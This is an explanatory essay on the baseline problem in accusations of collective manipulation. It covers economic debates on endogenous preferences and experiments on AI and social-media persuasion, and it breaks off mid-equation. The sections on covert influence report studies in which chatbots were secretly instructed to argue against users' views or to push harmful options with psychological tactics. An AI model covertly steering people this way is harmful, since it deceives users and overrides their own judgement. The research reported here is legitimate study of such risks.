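# Endogenous preferences and the baseline problem for claims of collective manipulation

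## What is the baseline problem?

The baseline problem is a difficulty for anyone who claims that some influence has manipulated a whole population. Such a claim compares what people want now with a baseline, such as what they wanted before or what they would want if they knew more. Schools, families, markets, newspapers and election campaigns also shape what people want, and most people accept most of that shaping. So a critic who accuses one influence of corrupting the public has to explain why the others do not. The problem is old in economics and political thought, but it has become more pressing because AI assistants and recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees) now help shape the wishes of very many people at once.

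### Preferences and manipulation

A preference is somebody's ranking of one thing above another. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where A can be one person or a group. The ranking is A's own, so A can prefer X to Y even if X is worse. It also concerns value, whereas a belief concerns facts. Thinking that a carbon tax lowers emissions is a belief, while ranking a country with the tax above the same country without it is a preference. A change in the belief will often change the preference. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles 1998) gives the example of someone who enjoys ice cream only as long as she believes it will not make her fat.

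Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, to cover values, habits and moral commitments as well as tastes, and political attitudes belong on that list too. He also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. A clerk who stays late because her manager is watching has responded to an incentive. If she moves to an office where nobody checks and still stays late, the first job has changed what she wants. In the same way, a recommender system that fills a screen with cookery videos will make people watch more of them, but it has changed their preferences only if they go looking for cookery elsewhere.

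Economists long took preferences as given. Bowles traces the habit to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Real people grow up among others, and Bowles compares the way they learn preferences to picking up an accent, which may be deliberate but need not be. One of his examples, from the psychologist Leon Festinger, is a factory worker who becomes a foreman. Giving orders conflicts with the opinions he held on the shop floor, so one would expect him to adopt other foremen's opinions fairly quickly, even if nobody sets out to persuade him.

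A preference is *endogenous* when it was produced or changed by the institutions, markets or messages that people use it to judge. The foreman's new approval of the factory's hierarchy is endogenous, so it is weak evidence that the hierarchy is good. Bowles concludes more generally that economists can neither predict nor coherently evaluate a policy's effects if they ignore what the policy does to preferences. A policy that creates its own supporters, for example, will do well on any test that counts supporters. The broader view that preferences form through social life, rather than existing fully formed before it, is called the social construction of preferences.

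Manipulation, in the sense that matters for a public accusation, is illegitimate influence that stops short of coercion. A mugger coerces by leaving the victim only one tolerable option, whereas a manipulator leaves the options alone and interferes with how the victim chooses among them. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people honest reasons. Many kinds of influence fall between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration there, but also gruesome pictures on the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would condemn. Philosophers have tried to define the bad kinds as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, but none of these accounts has won general agreement. Most of them also leave wrongness out of the definition, and the philosopher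 Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad. But someone who says that an AI company is manipulating the public is accusing it of wrongdoing.

AI researchers have inherited the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. Because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice, the report also discusses persuasion that some readers might think neutral or beneficial, such as a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes a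 similar position, that the distinction matters in theory but is hard to sustain in practice because many ordinary exchanges mix the two. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a company must define manipulation before it can monitor its model for it, and rules strict enough to stop manipulation would probably also hamper AI systems that teach or console.

### The sceptical argument

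Better definitions might resolve some of this disagreement, but a sceptic about collective manipulation thinks the problem is more fundamental.

1. To call an influence on preferences manipulation is to say that it moved them away from where they should have been. That implies a comparison with some other preferences.
2. Society has already shaped every set of preferences available for the comparison, whether people's earlier ones, their neighbours' or the ones they would otherwise have had.
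3. So no neutral point exists from which to call one shaping a corruption and another normal.

People with different politics can use this argument. A defender of an AI company can use it to dismiss every complaint about the company's chatbot, and a radical critic can use it to condemn the school along with the chatbot.

The claim that manipulation involves a comparison looks right, and definitions of manipulation often contain an implicit one. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do what they were "not initially inclined to do". The word "initially" makes the baseline the person as she was before the manipulator arrived. The claim that society has shaped every available preference is also very nearly right. Bowles quotes psychologists who found that newborns dislike pain and bitter tastes and like sweetness, and that people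 acquire almost all their other preferences. These exceptions are of little use to the critic of a political chatbot, because none of them is a political preference.

The sceptic's argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, which needs the unstated premise that only an unshaped preference could serve as a baseline. There is no obvious reason to accept this premise. Every banknote in a person's wallet came from somebody else, and we can still tell wages from stolen money by looking at how the money changed hands. A critic of manipulation might likewise look at how a preference came about. The comparison is imperfect, since the law says in some detail which transfers of money are valid, while the rules for valid changes of mind are still in dispute. That is a reason to argue about the rules, but it does not show that there are none.

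A baseline can also be a standard rather than anybody's actual preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. Suppose a campaign frightens voters with a crime wave that never happened. Their fear does not fit the situation, regardless of what they felt last year or who taught them to feel it. This answers the sceptic well for beliefs and tolerably well for emotions. What makes a desire faulty is much less clear, and most disputes about collective manipulation concern desires. Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whether the norms that count are the manipulator's own or the correct ones.

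Some people draw a more practical conclusion from the sceptic's second step, that nobody can be at fault for exerting influence if it is unavoidable. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice appears, meant to steer people towards a better option) have argued this way, since a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which some bumping is inevitable but a shove is still inexcusable. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses the crush as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

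The example counters the view that any particular influence is acceptable because all preferences are influenced by something, but it does not supply a baseline. Jones meant to push his rival, while an algorithm that tests thousands of page designs and keeps the ones that hold attention may exert an influence that no person intended. Much deliberate influence, such as a school curriculum, is also acceptable.

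The argument shows that nobody can identify the right baseline from the facts alone, but it does not show that baselines are impossible. A critic who picks one is judging which influences are acceptable, and she must defend that judgement to the people she accuses.

### How much changed, and whether the change was legitimate

Part of the confusion arises because people use "baseline" in answering two different questions. The first is how much an influence changed what people want. This is a causal question, and the answer is the difference between what people want now and what they would have wanted without the influence. The second is whether the change was legitimate. Here the baseline is a standard, and measurement alone can't settle the question.

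How much an influence changes people's preferences does not determine whether it is manipulative. A literacy campaign may transform what a generation wants from life, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A forged letter in the last week of an election may sway only one voter in a hundred, but the forger has still done something wrong. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a new field of "preference science" that treats preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation as separate categories.

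Whether a system changed people's preferences is a separate question from whether it manipulated them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, criticise work that equates manipulation with any significant change in preference. People's preferences change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good. A stricter proposal counts all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues offer the counterexample of a program that learns the best order in which to set a pupil mathematics exercises. Its purpose is to change what the pupil thinks. The causal question is also difficult, because a change has to be measured against what would have happened without the system, and "without the system" can mean several things.

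A hypothetical case shows how far the verdicts can differ. Suppose 40% of a country supports a policy before an AI assistant comes into wide use. Without the assistant, support would have risen gradually to 44%. With it, support reaches 50%. Among people who get full information and time to think, support is 52%. Of those who changed their minds, 30% would have approved of the change in advance, and 85% approve of it afterwards.

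| Baseline | Figure | Verdict on the 50% |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted earlier | 40% | Support has moved 10 points |
| What they would have wanted without the assistant | 44% | The assistant moved it 6 points |
| What they would want if well informed | 52% | The assistant brought support closer to where it should be |
| Approval in advance | 30% of those who changed | Most would not have approved, so the change looks illegitimate |
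| Approval afterwards | 85% of those who changed | Most are content, so the change looks legitimate |

The first two rows measure change, and neither number is grounds for an accusation of manipulation without a further argument. The other three rows concern legitimacy and give conflicting results. None of the figures shows whether the assistant argued honestly or lied, which some people would consider the only thing worth knowing.

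### From one person to a population

The invented case supplies every figure. When a single person has been deceived, similar information is often available. Suppose a man tells his elderly aunt, falsely, that her daughter has been stealing from her, and the aunt changes her will. Her old will records what she wanted before. Her friends, who never heard the story, can say whether the new will is in character. The best check is to tell her the truth and see whether she changes the will back. All of these checks rely on people and documents that the nephew's lie did not affect. They work even though the aunt's upbringing shaped her love for her daughter.

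These checks work less well for a population. Opinion polls record earlier wishes, but over ten years some respondents die, young people come of age, and events would have changed many minds anyway. A public also has no single earlier will. In the invented case, 40% of the country wanted the policy all along, so "the public did not want this" was true only of a majority. Telling everyone the truth and asking again is also harder, because the correction has to reach people through newspapers, platforms and assistants, which may be the influences under suspicion.

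The loss of unaffected peers is probably the most serious loss. Experiments can supply such peers on a small scale. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers generally ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them AI-generated text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. If the researchers also randomly assign some people to a group that gets neither, they can estimate the average effect quite well. In this one respect a population is easier to study than a single person, because with thousands of participants researchers can detect a shift too small for any participant to notice.

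But the participants in such a trial live among people who took no part in it. When most of a country uses the same few assistants, people who never use one still talk to friends and read journalists who do, and vote for parties that have adjusted to the new opinions. If the assistants' influence reaches these non-users in the same direction, comparing users with non-users will understate the effect. Non-users are also an unusual group, since they chose not to use an assistant.

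## How much do schools, media, markets, campaigns and AI systems change what people want?

The sceptic's argument rests on the factual premise that society has already shaped every set of preferences a critic could use for comparison. This premise is hard to deny but vague, because it covers both a school that makes someone patriotic for life and a leaflet that changes her opinion of a bus lane for a week. How much it matters depends on how large and lasting the effects are, and researchers have measured quite a few of them.

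To measure the effect of an influence, researchers compare people exposed to it with a control group who were not. The *control condition* is whatever the control group got instead, such as no message, a chat about pets or a rival message. Experimenters choose this baseline. The reported effect is the difference between the two groups, so it can change with the control condition even when the influence is the same.

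Experiments can measure whether an influence changes what people want, even though everyone in the control group has already been shaped by parents, teachers and television. The other group has been shaped by them too, and with random assignment these earlier influences roughly cancel out when researchers compare the groups. But an experiment cannot detect the effect of an influence that both groups share.

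### Schools, television and markets

Economists cannot randomly assign children to ten years of different schooling, so they look for natural experiments. China's government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools in different provinces in different years. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) compared university students who had studied the new textbooks with students who had just missed them. Those who had studied the new textbooks viewed China's political system more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The comparison group had studied the old textbooks, which the government also produced, so the study measures the effect of changing textbooks but not the effect of either textbook compared with no political teaching.

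The division of Germany lasted much longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people who were ill, old or out of work. This is closer to a deep political value than to an opinion about one policy. Part of the gap may be self-interest, since the East was poorer. The choice of baseline is also arbitrary here, because the same gap can be described as communism raising support for state provision, if West Germans are the control group, or as forty years of capitalism lowering it, if East Germans are.

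*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns that had Fox News, a conservative cable channel, before the 2000 presidential election with towns that did not. The Republican vote grew slightly more in the towns that had it. This measures the effect of adding one channel, not of television as a whole, because the other towns still had plenty of other television. Votes are also an indirect measure of preferences, because a channel can change a result by getting its sympathisers to the polls without changing anyone's preferences.

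Markets have been easier to study by experiment. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave randomly chosen people money to invest in shares for some weeks. The investors moved to the right on economic questions compared with people who did not invest. Nobody had argued with them about politics, so this is a case of the unplanned learning that Bowles compares to picking up an accent.

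### Campaigns and conversations

Deliberate political persuasion often has little effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled field experiments on American campaigns and found that contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on which candidates people chose in general elections. The controls were voters whom the campaign had left alone, but who were still exposed to the rest of the election.

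Survey experiments, in which researchers can make sure that people see the message, tend to find that advertising has small effects and chatbots have larger ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Of the seven models they tested, Claude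 models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

An advertisement is a weak comparison, though, because it can't respond to what a person says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, to account for any change caused simply by chatting or by answering the same question twice.

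Relative to that control, ordinary people recruited online moved agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

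In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than those who chatted about a neutral topic, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. A milder conversation may have no effect on giving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the control group with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people chose, at least in a sample of 572 that included the human advisers.

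Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their policy experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation.

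### Covert influence

All of these persuaders argued openly for a position. A more natural worry about AI assistants is that people will use them for something else and come away with different politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

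- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

One likely reason is exposure. An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment with an open conversation ensures the first step by paying people to take part. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom raise economic policy, which leaves a covert persuader that has to wait for the topic with few chances to influence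 them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

The baseline was an ordinary chatbot, which the control group used for eight weeks. That is the right baseline for estimating what a hidden political campaign would add to a normal product. But it cannot show whether the normal product already tilts its users' political views, because any such effect would occur in the control group too.

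The choice of baseline matters even more in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems about purchases or personal conflicts. For each problem, they classed one option as best and three as harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. Two of the agents had hidden instructions to push a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics. The third, the control, was a "neutral" agent that the researchers had designed to benefit the user.

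In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative agents. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral agent, but the gap is large on either figure. Giving one manipulative agent a list of tactics made little difference. Most users of the manipulative agents thought them helpful, although 29% of those who discussed purchases with the tactical agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

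But the neutral agent also changed minds. In the financial problems, people switched to the best option in 32% of cases after talking to it, compared with about 5% after talking to the manipulative agents. The control group therefore shows what people prefer after good advice, not what they would have preferred on their own. The researchers decided which advice was "good", which is fairly safe when one of the bad options is a product that doesn't exist, but would be much less safe if the options were political parties. Adding a group that talked to no agent would have shown how much of the gap came from harm by the manipulative agents and how much from help by the neutral one.

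AI writing assistants can influence people without any conversation. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about contested questions such as the death penalty. Some received autocomplete suggestions biased towards one side, and their stated attitudes moved towards that side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the first experiment had 1,485 participants, including one group that wrote without help and another that read a fixed list of arguments for the same position. The suggestions moved people more than the list did. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not use the suggestions. The researchers surveyed attitudes right after the task, so it is unknown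 how long the shift lasts.

### Switching a feed on and switching it off

The clearest demonstration that the starting point matters comes from social media. In the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one.

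This amounts to two experiments. In the first, 1,206 people began on the chronological feed; the controls stayed on it and the rest switched to the algorithmic feed. Those who switched shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. In the second experiment, 3,759 people began on the algorithmic feed; the controls stayed on it and the rest switched to the chronological feed. The political attitudes of those who switched did not detectably change.

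Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Unless they unfollowed them, these users still saw the activists' posts on the chronological feed after turning the algorithm off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had always used the chronological setting.

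The size of the algorithm's influence depends on what it is compared with. The algorithm has a political effect compared with never having turned it on, but appears to have none compared with turning it off today. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election and found no effect on political attitudes. That experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, though many people took the result as good news about feeds.

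People who choose the chronological feed are unusual, and the asymmetry might arise because they respond more strongly to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they acknowledge that a difference in personality could still account for some of it. Both feeds are part of X, so neither control group shows what people's politics would be without the platform.

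### Beliefs, attitudes and values

These researchers measured different things, not all of them preferences. In *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI and became less convinced of it. A control group chatted about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time by chance, and the control group shows how much of the drop this explains. The conversations about the conspiracy theory changed a belief about facts, but not necessarily what the participants wanted.

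Most of the political experiments measured policy attitudes, which are preferences but often depend on beliefs. The attitudes in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied probably did, since the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's attitudes, whether or not the claims were accurate. Much of the 13-point shift may therefore have come from people applying the same values to new beliefs, some of them false.

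*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people want. Participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the researchers asked them before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal problems. Using the chatbot for emotional support shifted that choice, even among people who had not picked the topic. The study compared people assigned to personal, non-personal or open topics, so the baseline was another way of using a chatbot.

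Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper on how AI systems shape preferences, distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The AI experiments mostly concern people's more superficial opinions, and researchers who also measured deeper attitudes found less change in them. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed changed people's views of current events but not which party they identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take longer than several weeks to shift. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if feeds never changed identities at all.

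It is tempting to line up all the numbers and declare a winner, but they do not form a single scale.

| Study | Control condition | Outcome | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Non-political chat | Agreement from 0 to 100 | About 13 points, then 1.9 after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Non-political chat | Gift out of £1 | 21 pence |
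| Velez and colleagues, covert | Ordinary chatbot | Attitude to one policy | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Ordinary chatbot | Attitude to one policy | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Helpful agent | Switch to a harmful option | 42% against 13% |
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | Chronological feed | Policy and news views | 0.12 standard deviations |
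| Gauthier and colleagues, off | Algorithmic feed | Policy and news views | None detectable |

Different units are one obstacle to comparing these effects. A 13-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean that everybody became slightly more favourable without anyone changing sides, whereas a 21-point shift on a yes-or-no question means that 21 more people in every hundred gave the other answer. Even within the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert chatbot in standard deviations and about twenty times in percentage points, although rounding explains part of the difference between those ratios.

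The studies also differ in dose and timing. One group got 14 minutes of concentrated argument and another got seven weeks of scrolling. Researchers usually measured the effect of a conversation as soon as it ended, when it was largest, while the German comparison measures what remained after decades. Changing people's attitudes also does not reliably change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. So these experiments cannot establish whether chatbots shape people more or less than schools do. Whether equal effects would deserve equal judgement is a separate question.

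### Slow change across a population

The sceptic's premise is about how people acquire preferences. Short experiments provide little evidence about this because they start with adults who already have preferences and try to change those preferences over a few minutes or weeks. The better evidence for the premise is historical. Besides the German comparison, Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values depend on conditions early in life and that a society's values change largely as younger generations replace older ones. If so, a new influence could transform a country's values in forty years while barely affecting today's adults, and a trial with adult participants would miss it.

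Small effects on adults might also add up if they last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared people who had a persuasive chat with an AI against a control group who did not, and found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months, far more than the 0.01% or so that would be left if the effect shrank to 40% of its size every month ($0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$). The comparison is rough because the two projects used different AI models, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part stays.

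The important unknown is what happens to that small part when the conversations continue. Suppose one conversation leaves a lasting change of 2 points. Ten conversations pushing the same way might leave 20 points if each adds to the last, only 2 if the later ones repeat what the person has already heard, or less than 2 if she hears the other side in between. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The eight weeks of covert argument came closest to testing repetition, and their total effect was very small, but that result doesn't show how sustained open argument would work.

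*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI systems were as persuasive in practice as they are in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using them with visible results, and that no such results have appeared. This is decent evidence against large, sudden, planned swings in opinion, but weaker evidence against gradual drift, which would not look like a campaign and might leave no unaffected group for comparison. A shift of one point a year would not stand out from the ordinary movements of opinion polls, but after twenty years it would have changed the majority on many questions.

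## Does a preference count for less because society produced it?

Because institutions form preferences, a critic of manipulation has to decide whether a preference counts for less when it comes from outside the person. If it does, the baseline is what a person would want if nobody had ever taught her anything, sold her anything or persuaded her. Economists argued about this question for consumer goods in the mid-twentieth century, but much of what they said also applies to political opinions.

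### The dependence effect

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) questioned the assumption that a rich country urgently needs to produce more. He argued that production creates wants as well as satisfying them. One household's new car makes the neighbours want one, and manufacturers pay advertisers to create demand for what they are about to sell. Galbraith called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the output that is supposed to satisfy them. He concluded that a manufacturer who made people want a product cannot rely on the usual defence of production, which is that people want the goods.

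His fairly modest conclusion was that economists can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher, because higher production brings more wants along with more goods. Welfare may be the same at both levels.

Galbraith gave several reasons for this, some better than others. He wrote that a want must originate with a person to be urgent, which would cast doubt on everything people learn to want. His own illustration is a counterexample. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning, filling him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. Galbraith thought there would be every reason to find the man his chamber pots. Only if the man had bred the demons himself, and stirred them up further by trying to satisfy them, should he wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". So the problem is that the effort to satisfy a want produces more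 of it, not that the want comes from outside.

In another of his examples, a humanitarian collects money for hospital beds while the town doctor runs over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The pedestrians need those beds as badly as any other patient does, even though the doctor caused their injuries. But he deserves no credit for meeting a need he created, and the town should probably stop him before it builds another ward.

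Galbraith also argued that a want cannot be very urgent if advertising can create it, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he wants food. This is true of hunger, but someone with high blood pressure may feel well and need a lot of persuading to take her tablets, even though they are important to her health.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied to Galbraith in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepted most of Galbraith's facts. He wrote that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are probably innate, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that if only innate wants mattered, the whole of human culture would be unimportant.

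Literature was Hayek's main example. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote one, and Hayek admitted that his taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately instil a taste for literature in children and even employ writers to help. The producers of literature create demand for it, as detergent companies do for detergent, but hardly anyone concludes that literature is therefore worthless.

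Hayek then objected to the idea that producers "create" wants, if this means that they decide what people will want. Each producer tries to make people like its product, but its rivals do the same for theirs, and people also copy their neighbours. Producers' uncoordinated efforts are one part of the environment that shapes tastes, and each consumer still chooses among the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought that no producer could.

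### What the reply leaves standing

The literature example shows that a preference's social origin does not by itself make it worth less, in politics as well as in shopping. A woman who learned from her parents to care about free speech is in the same position as Hayek with his taste for Trollope. So a political chatbot is not objectionable merely because its users' new opinions came from outside them.

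The example does not show that the circular justification works. Hayek's readers already valued novels for what they do for readers, independently of how well they sold. A government that has spent ten years teaching children to admire it has no such independent support. The children's admiration may matter a great deal to them, but it does not give the government a mandate, just as the foreman's new opinions did not justify the factory.

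Hayek's concession also covers more than he seems to have thought. He wrote as if an influence were either one among many or in complete control, but it can be anywhere in between. A broadcaster that can move two voters in every hundred can decide an election in a country split 51 to 49 without determining anyone's opinion. Hayek added that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh the effect. That is plausible if those people have heard from different producers, but if they have all heard from the same one, their example spreads that producer's influence further.

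The effects found in experiments on chatbots come nowhere near determining what anyone wants. To use this exception against an AI company, a critic would have to show that the company had an unusual degree of control, more likely over the balance of opinion in a population than over any one user.

The argument from competition has a further gap. Rival car makers' advertisements may cancel out in their effect on which brand people choose, but they all favour cars over buses. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, mentions British hat makers who advertised as an industry to sell hats in general. He also describes a common complaint that advertisements taken together encourage a narrow view of what matters in life. No single advertiser has to intend that effect or be able to produce it alone.

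### A purchase that is both a loss and a gain

If the origin of a preference does not decide how much it counts, an economist might ignore origins and ask only whether people got what they wanted. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by how well off they leave people, does roughly this. Its standard test, the Pareto criterion, counts a change as an improvement if it leaves somebody better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off.

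A test of whether a change benefits someone by her own preferences can give two answers when the change alters those preferences. Suppose a woman values a scarf at £6 before an advertising campaign and at £10 after it, and she pays £8. By her earlier tastes she has lost £2, and by her later tastes she has gained £2. Both sums are correct. Her earlier tastes have no special claim to be neutral, since they came from her mother, her friends and last year's advertisements. Averaging the two results gives zero, but this assumes that both sets of tastes deserve equal weight, which is the point in dispute.

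Adding everyone else to the calculation does not help. Suppose the scarf cost £7 before the campaign, and a man who valued it at £9 was going to buy one anyway. The campaign raises his valuation to £11 and the price to £8. Each scarf costs £5 to make, so the seller's profit per scarf rises from £2 to £3, before subtracting the £3 cost of the campaign.

| Effect of the campaign | The woman | The man | The seller | Total |
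|---|---|---|---|---|
| By earlier tastes | −£2 | −£1 | +£1 | −£2 |
| By later tastes | +£2 | −£1 | +£1 | +£2 |

The man would have had the scarf in any case and now pays £1 more for it, so he is £1 worse off by either set of tastes. Steedman considers judging every case by both sets of tastes, but points out that this only works when the two agree. When they disagree, as they do about the woman, the Pareto test gives no answer. Steedman concludes, following the economist Michael McPherson, that one has to ask how the preferences came about.

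An advertisement might raise a woman's valuation of a scarf from £6 to £10. If it truthfully told her that the scarf was wool, £10 looks like the better guide to her interests, but if the scarf was really acrylic, £6 does. Neither figure is more accurate if the advertisement only showed a film star wearing the scarf. Steedman has a still more awkward case, in which an advertiser falsely announces that something is in fashion and enough people believe it to make it true.

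He also reports the philosopher Roger Crisp's argument that people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. This desire would count against a campaign even if its customers were delighted with their scarves. But we cannot use it to set the baseline, because to apply it we would already have to know which campaigns were manipulative.

### Judging advertising by both sets of tastes

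In 1978 the economists Dixit and Norman asked, in *Advertising and Welfare*, whether sellers advertise slightly too much. This is a narrower question than whether a whole campaign was good or bad, and they found that the answer is the same under either set of tastes.

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sets out the reasoning for a monopolist. Suppose that the firm already advertises at whatever level earns it the most, and consider the last small amount. It raises the price slightly and brings in a few more customers. These customers were almost indifferent before and are almost indifferent now, so their gain or loss is negligible by either set of tastes. The existing customers are in the position of the man with the scarf, and their loss is the seller's gain. So

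$$\Delta W \approx \Delta \Pi - Q\,\Delta P$$

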